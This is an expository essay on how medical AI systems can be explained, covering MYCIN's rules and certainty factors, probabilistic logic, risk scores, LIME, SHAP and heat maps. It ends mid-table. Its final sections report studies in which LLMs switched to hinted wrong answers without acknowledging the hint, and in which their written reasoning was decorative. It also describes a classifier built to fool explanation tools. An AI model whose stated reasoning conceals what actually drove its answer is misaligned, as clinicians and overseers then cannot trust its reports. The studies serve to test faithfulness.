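One of MYCIN's shortest rules bars the program from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under 8. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant, but not why the rule was correct. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, fills in the missing steps:

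```
tetracycline in a young child
  -> the drug binds in growing bones (chelation)
  -> the teeth discolour
  -> this is an undesirable change in the body
  -> do not give the drug
```

MYCIN's rule contains only the first and last steps of this chain, so neither the WHY command nor the HOW command shows that the rule is meant to protect the teeth. This omission matters most when the rule should be broken. A doctor who knows that the rule prevents stained teeth can sometimes justify breaking it to treat an infection that might otherwise kill the child.

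The experts may not have had the missing steps in mind. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they offered reasons slowly and tentatively. The middle steps are the same for every patient, so a working doctor doesn't need to go through them. There is also no obvious place for an explanation to stop, since the tetracycline chain soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. How much explanation is enough depends on what the reader knows. Most readers are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know that people don't want black teeth.

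Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds:

- Identification: the rule classifies something by its properties. A Gram-negative rod that grows only without oxygen may be *Bacteroides* (0.6).
- Cause: a process in the body connects the condition to the conclusion, as in the tetracycline rule.
- World fact: the rule rests on common knowledge. A male patient is not pregnant.
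- Domain fact: the rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient swallowed a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the patient did not receive an adequate dose.

For three of these, naming the definition, property or everyday fact is enough of an explanation. Causal rules need much more, but MYCIN prints them in the same if-then form as the others. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book on the project, adds that this form does not distinguish a causal link from a statistical correlation, or even from a chance association such as a run of *E. coli* infections among left-handed patients at one hospital. A doctor would want to handle these kinds of link very differently.

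Clancey's fullest example is Rule 543, the steroids rule. It applies when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial. It suggests *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Clancey distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that surround such a rule. Support is the reason the rule is true. This one holds because steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Structure is how the rule's terms fit into wider classes. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and all three organisms are Gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of meningitis. Strategy is the plan that leads to considering the rule, in this case a decision to look for anything that would widen the list of possible causes. MYCIN's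 rules left most of this knowledge implicit, and its knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

These gaps became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that was running by early 1979. GUIDON gave a student one of MYCIN's cases and compared the student's questions and hypotheses with MYCIN's. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) prints a session in which the student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis* as the cause of an infection, citing the patient's age. GUIDON replied that an age of 34 was not evidence for *Neisseria*, even though MYCIN had a rule linking ages 15 to 55 with that organism. MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON could not identify age as the condition that mattered medically.

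Age serves a different purpose in another rule, which suggests the bacterium *Diplococcus* if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Here the age condition only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Both rules list age among their conditions in the same way, so a doctor reading a trace could easily mistake the second age condition for evidence about the disease.

*Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN's builders were wrong to assume that a knowledge base good enough to solve cases would be good enough to teach from. This finding limits the second premise but doesn't refute it, because a specialist can often supply the missing reasons from memory. Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline could criticise MYCIN's rules because they knew infectious disease. But the program was meant for doctors who needed a specialist's advice, and those doctors are less likely to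 know why a rule holds.

### Adding the reasons afterwards

One remedy is to write down the missing reasons. Clancey wrote a program that restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that an alcoholic may breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that alcoholism weakens the body's defences. A reader still has to know that the bacteria normally live in the mouth and that they travel through the blood from the lungs to the lining of the brain.

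William Swartout's XPLAIN instead produced explanations from a record of how an advisory program had been built. Wallis and Shortliffe summarise the method in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. An expert supplies a model of the medical domain and a set of general principles, and a "writer" program uses them to build a system that advises on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The writer records the decisions it makes while building the system. When a doctor later questions the advice, XPLAIN can draw on that record, the model and the principles, as well as the steps the finished system took. XPLAIN can therefore explain a rule with the same knowledge the writer used to create it, and nobody has to write a justification for that knowledge afterwards.

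Both remedies assume that someone knows the correct reason. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Clancey notes that biological research has discredited this explanation, although it still helps students remember a useful sign. If a programmer attached the explanation to the rule, a doctor might find the rule more convincing, but it would be no more reliable.

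Clancey originally thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. By 1993 he called it a "design rationale", an account that people give of why they chose one version of a rule over another, given how the earlier version had worked in practice. Many such accounts are possible for and against the same rule, and they change with circumstances. On this view, a printed justification is one more thing for a doctor to assess, though it can still be useful. MYCIN's builders recorded each rule's author, date, justification and supporting literature as text. The program could not reason with this text, but a sceptical reader could follow it up.

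### Why the questions come in a given order

In one consultation, MYCIN asked in succession about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, inflammation of the epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. A doctor would probably have grouped these questions by suspected organism. MYCIN instead tried the rules for its current goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule number 543.

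The WHY command cannot explain why MYCIN came to one rule before another. In this case there was no medical reason to give.

The experts had chosen the order of conditions inside a rule. Rule 543 mentions meningitis before bacteria, so MYCIN establishes that the patient has meningitis, then that the meningitis is bacterial, and only then considers particular organisms. When Clancey listed MYCIN's goals in the order in which the program settled them, he found a sensible plan that moved from general categories to specific ones. The plan existed only in the order of conditions joined by "and", which makes no difference in ordinary logic, and he had to draw diagrams of the rule set to recover it.

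NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN's knowledge for teaching, made the diagnostic strategy explicit. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, describe how they stored the strategy in meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules, and kept it apart from the medical facts. Under one meta-rule, the program pursues any unusual causes of its current hypothesis. For bacterial meningitis, it looks up the causes marked as unusual, finds the Gram-negative rods, and asks whether the patient's defences are weak before it asks about white blood cells. The program asks the general question first, as a doctor would, and the principle behind that order can be used to explain it.

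Some of the strategy was still hidden. NEOMYCIN compared related diseases before examining the subtypes of any one of them, and this preference was implicit in the order of the meta-rules. Clancey later noticed a drawback to making such preferences explicit. If a programmer replaces the advice to ask general questions first with the exact conditions under which a doctor would do so, the program needs more information and may fail to apply the advice where it would have helped.

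The hidden order probably doesn't make the final diagnosis much harder for a doctor to check. MYCIN tried every relevant rule, and *Major Lessons from This Work* describes its line of reasoning as logically equivalent to what other control methods would have produced. But order does affect how well a doctor can follow a consultation in progress. MYCIN usually asked 50 or 60 questions, and its users could not volunteer a fact or steer the program away from a line of reasoning they knew would fail.

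### Certainty factors

MYCIN's traces also contain numbers, and a doctor who wants to judge a conclusion has to know what they mean. The original definition of a certainty factor (CF) uses probabilities. If evidence e makes a hypothesis h more likely, the certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

CF = [P(h | e) − P(h)] ÷ [1 − P(h)]

If the evidence makes the hypothesis less likely, the denominator becomes P(h) and the result is negative. In practice, the builders asked the experts how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew the conditions were true, and the experts did not calculate anything.

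When two rules bear on the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their certainty factors x and y as follows:

- both positive: x + y − xy
- both negative: x + y + xy
- opposite signs: (x + y) ÷ (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)

For an alcoholic adult who has bacterial meningitis, is on steroids and has very few white blood cells, MYCIN combines the support for *E. coli* from three rules. The alcoholism rule contributes 0.2 and the steroids rule 0.4, which combine to 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.52. A rule about low white-cell counts contributes 0.75, which brings the total to 0.52 + 0.75 − 0.39 = 0.88. If a rule's own conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its least certain condition.

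MYCIN's formula for combining evidence of opposite signs dates from about 1977. Before that, the program added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a case in which eight or nine favourable rules bring a hypothesis to 0.999. One contrary rule of 0.8 then cuts it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold below which MYCIN disregarded a finding. The new formula gives 0.99. Traces printed before and after the change could therefore show the same rules leading to opposite decisions.

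A certainty factor measures the change in belief, so 0.88 does not mean a probability of 88%, as a reader is likely to assume. Adams showed how far the two can diverge. Suppose a body of evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first hypothesis has a certainty factor of (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, and the second has one of (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. The second hypothesis is less probable than the first, but MYCIN would rank it higher because it used certainty factors to compare beliefs.

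MYCIN's builders answered in part that when a hypothesis starts out very improbable, as any single organism on a long list does, its certainty factor is close to its probability. They admitted that the program also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the answers must start with a probability of 0.5 or above. MYCIN was also protected because it recommended treatment for a group of leading organisms. Its builders agreed that there would have been reason to doubt its choice if it had needed to name the single best diagnosis.

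### What the formula assumes

Adams's other objection is to the independence assumptions he needed to derive MYCIN's rule for combining favourable evidence from probability theory. The pieces of evidence must be independent of each other, both in the whole population and among patients with the disease. This limits which certainty factors can be used together, in a way that no expert would notice. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11, and one finding has a certainty factor of 0.7, which raises the probability to 8 in 11. Under Adams's assumptions, each finding multiplies the probability by a fixed amount, and this one multiplies it by 8. Since no probability can exceed 1, a second finding can multiply it by at most 11/8. Its certainty factor therefore cannot exceed about 0.04, and an expert who assigned it 0.4 would contradict the theory.

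*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman (2016) explains how to repair this by defining the certainty factor as (λ − 1) ÷ λ for favourable evidence with likelihood ratio λ. The combining formula then follows exactly from Bayes' theorem if the findings are conditionally independent.

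In the sore-throat example, pus on the tonsils has a likelihood ratio of 2.20, so its certainty factor is 0.55. The other three signs in the Centor score have certainty factors of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.32, and all four combine to 0.89. With a 10% prior, 0.89 corresponds to a probability of only 49%, which is still too high because the signs overlap. The likelihood ratio researchers measured for all four signs together gives a certainty factor of 0.74. A trace that listed the four rules with their numbers would be faithful, but it would not show the doctor that overlapping evidence had been counted twice.

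Heckerman traces the problem to the assumption that each rule can stand alone. A logical rule such as "if two lines are parallel, they do not meet" holds whatever else is true and however anyone found out that the lines are parallel. Uncertain rules can depend on other findings. A particular kind of rash is evidence for *Neisseria*, but much weaker evidence in a patient with leukaemia, because the leukaemia may explain the rash. MYCIN's experts handled this case by adding "and does not have leukaemia" to the rule, but handling every such interaction this way would have required a separate rule for every combination of findings. Heckerman recommends belief networks (another name for Bayesian networks, such as Pathfinder), which represent these dependencies directly. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Edward Shortliffe, who had helped to invent certainty factors,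 conclude that belief networks overcome many of the older method's limitations.

Many of MYCIN's numbers measured more than likelihood, a problem that no change of formula removes. The rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because the organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that the attempt to justify certainty factors theoretically was flawed, and suggests reading them as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion. Some numbers also depended on how the program worked. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, adjusted his numbers until their scale worked with the program's threshold of 0.2, and then kept to it. His colleague Jan Aikins worried in a 1976 message that a doctor in Boston might not be able to add a rule without upsetting the system. A doctor who sees 0.4 in a trace therefore cannot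 tell how much of it reflects likelihood, the danger of the infection, or tuning to suit the program.

Despite all this, MYCIN performed well. Adams thought this was because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered by rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale and running ten meningitis cases again. With steps of 0.2, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 allowed, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three, since one drug can cover many organisms. Doctors checking MYCIN's treatment advice could therefore ignore small differences between the numbers. The result is less reassuring for programs that output a ranked list of diseases, because changing the order changes the advice.

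### Probabilities inside a logic program

Probabilistic logic programming attempts to keep readable rules while giving the numbers a precise meaning. Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced one of the best-known systems, ProbLog, in 2007. It extends Prolog by letting a programmer put a probability in front of a fact or a rule. With invented figures, the earlier example of a breathless patient becomes:

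```
0.02::embolism.
0.10::pneumonia.
0.8::breathless :- embolism.
0.5::breathless :- pneumonia.
```

Each of the four lines describes an independent chance event. The first means that 2% of patients have an embolism, and the third that an embolism causes breathlessness 80% of the time. The four events can turn out in 16 ways, called possible worlds, each with a probability. Within any one world, the program is ordinary logic. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the worlds in which it follows.

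If a patient has both diseases, the chance of breathlessness is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. This is the certainty-factor formula again, but here the result has a clear meaning as the chance that at least one of two independent causes takes effect.

ProbLog can also reason from effects back to causes. Across all the worlds, the probability of breathlessness is 6.5%, and the probability of breathlessness together with an embolism is 1.6%. Learning that the patient is breathless therefore raises the probability of embolism from 2% to about 25%. If a scan then shows pneumonia, the probability of embolism falls to 3.5%, since the pneumonia already explains the breathlessness. ProbLog needs no rule connecting the two diseases to produce this result, whereas MYCIN's experts had to add this kind of interaction by hand for leukaemia and the rash.

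The program still makes independence assumptions, but a reader can find them. It treats embolism and pneumonia as unrelated, for example, and a doctor who disagrees can point to the lines that need changing. The probabilities still have to come from experts or data. The explanation also becomes harder to read, because the answer is a sum over many worlds rather than the result of a single proof. With 20 chance events there are more than a million worlds. ProbLog has efficient ways to compute the total, but a doctor can follow only the individual proofs that contribute to it.

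### Reading the parts and following the whole

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguishes two things people often mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from inputs to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part, such as an input, a rule or a weight, makes sense on its own. Lipton argues that rule-based models are not automatically better in either respect, and that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

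Unlike MYCIN, the nine-line program for ruling out pulmonary embolism is simulatable, since an emergency doctor can run it mentally at the bedside. Clancey, in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, puts MYCIN's knowledge base at about 450 rules at the time of his work on GUIDON, plus several hundred facts in tables. In a typical case, about 20% of the rules, or some 90, reached a conclusion, and hundreds more failed because a condition was not met. For many goals there were too many rules to discuss with a student. A doctor with a patient waiting would have less time than a student and would realistically read one branch of the trace.

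A shortened explanation is easier to follow, but a doctor cannot check the steps it omits. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that rated the complexity and importance of each concept and left out whatever seemed too simple or too advanced for the user. Asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, it gave a user of modest expertise two steps: the gland raises calcium in the blood, and the calcium causes stones. When asked for more detail, it gave four steps, including the breakdown of bone.

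Reading one branch, or even every rule, also doesn't show whether the rules work correctly together. In a 1976 memo reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Clancey wrote three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A cloudy sky and a forecast with a 20% chance of rain each count slightly towards rain (0.1), and summer counts strongly against it (−0.9). He considered each rule valid by itself. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, MYCIN's formula at the time gave −0.71, a confident prediction of dry weather. Clancey's own judgment was +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in summer, when he expected neither.

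He concluded that rules are independent only if an expert would accept the formula's result for every combination of them that could occur. Ten rules about the same conclusion can combine in more than a thousand ways. The second premise is therefore safest when the rules are few, have no numerical weights, and are read by someone who already knows the medicine behind them. In a system of MYCIN's size, a specialist could approve every rule in a trace and still have no assurance that the rules produced the right result in combination.

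## How far statistical models can be read or explained

The third premise of the case for rules is that statistical models cannot provide the faithful, checkable explanation that a trace does. Whether this is true depends on the model. A doctor can work through some statistical models by hand, but nobody can follow the billions of weights in an LLM.

### How coefficients become points

Logistic regression, the method behind the choice of the eight PERC questions, gives each finding a coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the findings a patient has:

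log odds of the outcome = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, and b₀ is the log odds for a patient with none of the findings. A coefficient of 0.69 means the finding doubles the odds.

To make a score for the bedside, researchers choose a unit, divide every coefficient by it and round the results to whole numbers. They then record how often the outcome occurred at each total. With invented coefficients for the risk of stroke and a unit of 0.6, the conversion looks like this:

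| Finding | Coefficient | Divided by 0.6 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stroke | 1.35 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Aged 75 or over | 0.68 | 1.13 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1 |

If b₀ is −3.0, the full model gives a risk of 16% for a patient whose only finding is a previous stroke, and 15% for an 80-year-old with diabetes. Both score 2 points, so rounding loses little accuracy here. But the points depend on the choice of unit, and a unit of 0.45 would have given 3, 2 and 1 points.

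The list of points is the whole computation, so it is as faithful an explanation as a rule-based system's trace. The coefficients are harder to interpret. Each one measures what a finding adds given the other findings in the model, so adding or dropping one variable can change the other coefficients and even reverse a sign.

CHADS₂ is a widely used score of this form. It estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause clots. Heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or over and diabetes count one point each, and a previous stroke or similar event counts two. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* points out that the designers of such scores chose the factors and weights partly by rules of thumb. It also describes an odd result from the study that calibrated CHA₂DS₂-VASc, an extended version with three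 more risk factors. Patients with 7 points had an estimated stroke risk of 9.6%, but patients with 8 points had a risk of 6.7%, perhaps because few patients scored that high. A doctor can follow every step of this score and still have no medical explanation for why an extra risk factor would lower a patient's risk.

### Rule lists learned from patient records

To learn a rule list for stroke, *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* applied Bayesian Rule Lists to insurance records of 12,586 Americans with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year. The records covered 4,146 drugs and conditions, as well as age and sex. The method has three steps:

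1. Find every condition, or pair of conditions, that is common enough in the records. With a threshold of 10%, this left about 2,200 candidates.
2. Search through ordered lists of these candidates by repeatedly adding, removing or moving one. The search favours lists that fit the data well, and a prior probability favours short lists with few conditions in each rule.
3. Choose a probable list of typical length, and attach a risk to each rule. The risk is (strokes + 1) ÷ (patients + 2), counting only patients whom no earlier rule has caught.

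One of the resulting lists has seven lines:

| First line that fits the patient | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
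| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

The order of the lines matters, because the 4.6% risk applies only to people aged 70 or under who match none of the first five. A 65-year-old who has had a mini-stroke, for example, matches one of those lines and has a risk of 23.8%.

Because the list is readable, a cardiologist can also find things to question in it. It omits high blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure, which are three of the five items in CHADS₂. Two 72-year-olds with no history of stroke or the other listed conditions both get 8.7%, even if one has all three diseases and the other has none. CHADS₂ would give them 3 points and 0. The 47.8% might also look high for a single year. Continued treatment of an old stroke could appear in insurance claims as a new one, but someone would have to check the records to confirm this.

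The researchers compared models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who did not. The rule lists averaged 0.756 and CHADS₂ scored 0.721, but the lists had an advantage because they learned from the same database that supplied the test patients. Averaging the predictions of many lists raised the AUC to 0.775, but the researchers acknowledge that the averaged model is no longer interpretable. They suggest showing a few of the lists as example explanations, though these would not fully represent how the model calculated its prediction.

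### The asthma finding

Additive models are more flexible than point scores and still readable. Instead of a fixed coefficient, each variable has a curve, and the model adds up the heights of the curves:

log odds = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

A doctor can see from the curve for age where the risk starts to climb. For a yes-or-no variable such as asthma, the curve is two values. Some versions add terms for pairs of variables, and a developer can draw each of these terms as a coloured grid.

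The best-known argument for such models is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper discusses a large mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. Another group on the project trained a rule-learning system on the same data, and one of the rules it learned was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

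Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they often sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of the others. The records linked asthma to survival, and the model could not separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the care it prompted. The rule accurately predicted what would happen under the usual care, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people by withholding the care that produced the low death rate.

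The neural network had trained on the same data and had probably also learned to treat asthma as protective, but nobody could find this pattern by inspection. A neural network's layers mix each input with all the others, so no single weight represents the effect of asthma. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem either, because those patients had received the same intensive care and a model with this pattern would have scored better on them.

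Someone who already suspected the problem could have changed the asthma entry for some patients and seen the network's prediction change, but the researchers were worried about patterns that nobody suspected. They decided that the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

Twenty years later, Caruana and his colleagues trained an additive model on data from about 14,000 of these patients. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, presumably for similar reasons. A developer who sees such a term in an additive model can set it to zero or have doctors redraw it without changing the other terms. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less reliable, since related variables such as asthma drugs could pick up the same pattern.

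The additive model made the same mistake as the rule learner, but the mistake was easier to see because it appeared as a single term. Finding it still took someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Readers of MYCIN's rules needed the same kind of medical knowledge.

### Rudin's argument and the problem of images and text

Cynthia Rudin, one of the inventors of Bayesian Rule Lists, made a general argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the same model, and the original would be unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which patients those are.

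Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, many models often fit the data about equally well, and she expects at least one to be simple. Developers may not look for a simple model because finding a good one takes more computation and expert time, and because a company can charge for a secret formula more easily than for a seven-line list.

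The argument is weakest where the inputs are hard to interpret individually. A chest X-ray is a grid of perhaps a million brightness values, and a rule about a single pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. The network has to find the useful features, such as a shadow at the base of the lung. Free text presents a similar problem, because the meaning of "no chest pain today, unlike last week" depends on how the words are combined.

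Rudin replies that developers can build readable structure into the network. One design compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and bases its answer on the similarities, so a doctor can see which training images affected the answer. The doctor still can't see why the network treats two parts as similar, which might be because they show the same disease or only because the same scanner gave them similar brightness.

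*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make language models themselves easier to read. For example, forcing most of a model's weights to zero leaves smaller circuits that researchers can identify more easily. But such a model has to be much larger than an ordinary one to match its abilities, which is impractical at the scale of current LLMs. Hospitals that want to use images or free text therefore mostly have to use an opaque model, with or without a separate explanation.

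### LIME, SHAP and heat maps

The most common methods for explaining opaque models estimate how much each input contributed to one prediction. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which creates many altered copies of a single patient's data and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

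LIME generates its copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can rank the findings differently. The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, which someone has to choose by deciding how similar to the patient a copy must be to count. Suppose a model predicts a high risk for both very low and very high body temperatures. For a patient at 38.5°C, LIME would show that a higher temperature raises the predicted risk if it used a narrow neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood were wide enough to include patients with hypothermia, it might show almost no effect.

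SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the findings to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of pneumonia when it has neither finding, 30% with fever alone, 20% with cough alone and 60% with both:

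- Fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 30.
- Cough adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 20.

The two contributions add up to exactly 50 points, the full rise from 10% to 60%, but they don't show that fever adds twice as many points when the patient also has a cough, which a doctor would want to know. A model in which fever always adds 30 points and cough always adds 20 would produce the same explanation for this patient.

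SHAP also has to estimate what the model would predict without a given finding, but most models need a value for every input. SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other patients. The result then depends on which patients are used, and some of the combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's predictions for them may be meaningless.

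LIME and common versions of SHAP rely on artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building a classifier that distinguished real cases from artificial ones. It used race to decide the real cases and a harmless variable to decide the artificial ones, and the explanations often pointed to the harmless variable. A hospital is unlikely to buy a model built to deceive it, but the experiment shows that such an explanation can be clear and plausible yet wrong about every real patient.

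For images, the usual explanation is a heat map highlighting the regions that most affected the result. One simple method calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another, Grad-CAM, uses the larger regions that the network's later layers respond to. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which should completely change a faithful map. Maps from the simple method and Grad-CAM did change, but some other methods still produced nearly the same map, which resembled an outline of the objects in the image.

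Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of an image affected a model's output, not why they did. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) illustrate this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* with a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia. The hottest area covers part of a lung, and a radiologist may assume that the model detected the cloudy patch there. But the model might have used the edge of the heart or an image detail with no medical meaning. People tend to assume that the model's output was based on whatever reason they would have had themselves.

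They conclude that current methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient, although developers can use them to look for faults across many cases. They argue that doctors should instead rely on thorough testing, as doctors already do for some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. But in the asthma case, ordinary testing would have approved the dangerous model, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A SHAP plot covering all the patients might well have shown that asthma lowered the network's predictions. Post-hoc explanations can therefore help developers notice a possible fault, though they cannot confirm it.

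### Testing the written reasoning of LLMs

LLMs can produce a different kind of explanation, known as a chain of thought, by writing out reasoning in ordinary language before or alongside an answer. An LLM generates each word from the words before it, so reasoning that comes before the answer can influence it, whereas LIME's explanations are post-hoc. Experiments are needed to determine whether the reasoning does influence the answer.

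Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step should matter enough that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer. The answer should depend on the stated reasoning rather than on something unmentioned. The reasoning should include every important cause of the answer. Its steps should also follow proper standards such as logic, though they apply this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

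Many developers assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of how the model worked. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 14 of the 35 on medicine depended on this assumption.

In a common test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In tests outside medicine that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

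*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on seven models with 1,804 medical questions and seven kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a supposed guideline and a reminder of the model's own earlier answer. Acknowledgement of the hint reached 84% for the best model, QwQ-32B, and was between 20% and 30% for GPT-4o. For two kinds of hint, the average across models was below 10%. These percentages seem to cover only the answers that a hint had changed, although the published formula divides by all the answers.

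Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When the prompt ended with a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. A model trained to follow instructions may treat such a blunt hint as an instruction, which could excuse the wrong answer but not a medical argument that leaves out the hint.

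In the same study, each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again, and the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. They take this as a sign that the answer often did not depend on those steps.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and removing one may not change the answer even if the model used it. In the meningitis case where three MYCIN rules gave *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.88, removing the alcoholism rule lowers the factor to 0.85 and leaves the conclusion unchanged, even though MYCIN did use that rule.

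Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, addressed this problem by examining the reasoning as well as the answer. They edited questions from four medical benchmarks, for instance by reversing a symptom, changing the patient's age or replacing "acute" with "chronic". Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model could reasonably keep its answer, but its reasoning should have reflected the new facts.

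In 72.9% of cases across 11 open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer changed. When asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, one model explained how to prevent the acute form. The researchers also deleted, altered or reordered steps in the reasoning and let the model continue. This had almost no effect on accuracy in a wider group of 14 models.

They call such reasoning decorative because it does not determine the answer. This is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, since decorative reasoning does not necessarily misdescribe what did determine the answer. The open models were also small by 2026 standards, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the rate ranged from 26% to 96%. Multiple-choice questions may make decorative reasoning more common, because a model that has memorized the answer does not need to work it out. Barez and colleagues report the view that written reasoning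 matters more in harder problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps.

### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Many recent LLMs write a long reasoning text and then a shorter answer for the user. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared the two. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions, which either asserted that a wrong option was correct or gave made-up clinical evidence for it. They then checked whether the model mentioned that sentence in a subset of 1,153 questions.

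| Model | Chose the asserted option | Mentioned the assertion in its answer | Chose the option with false evidence | Mentioned the false evidence in its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
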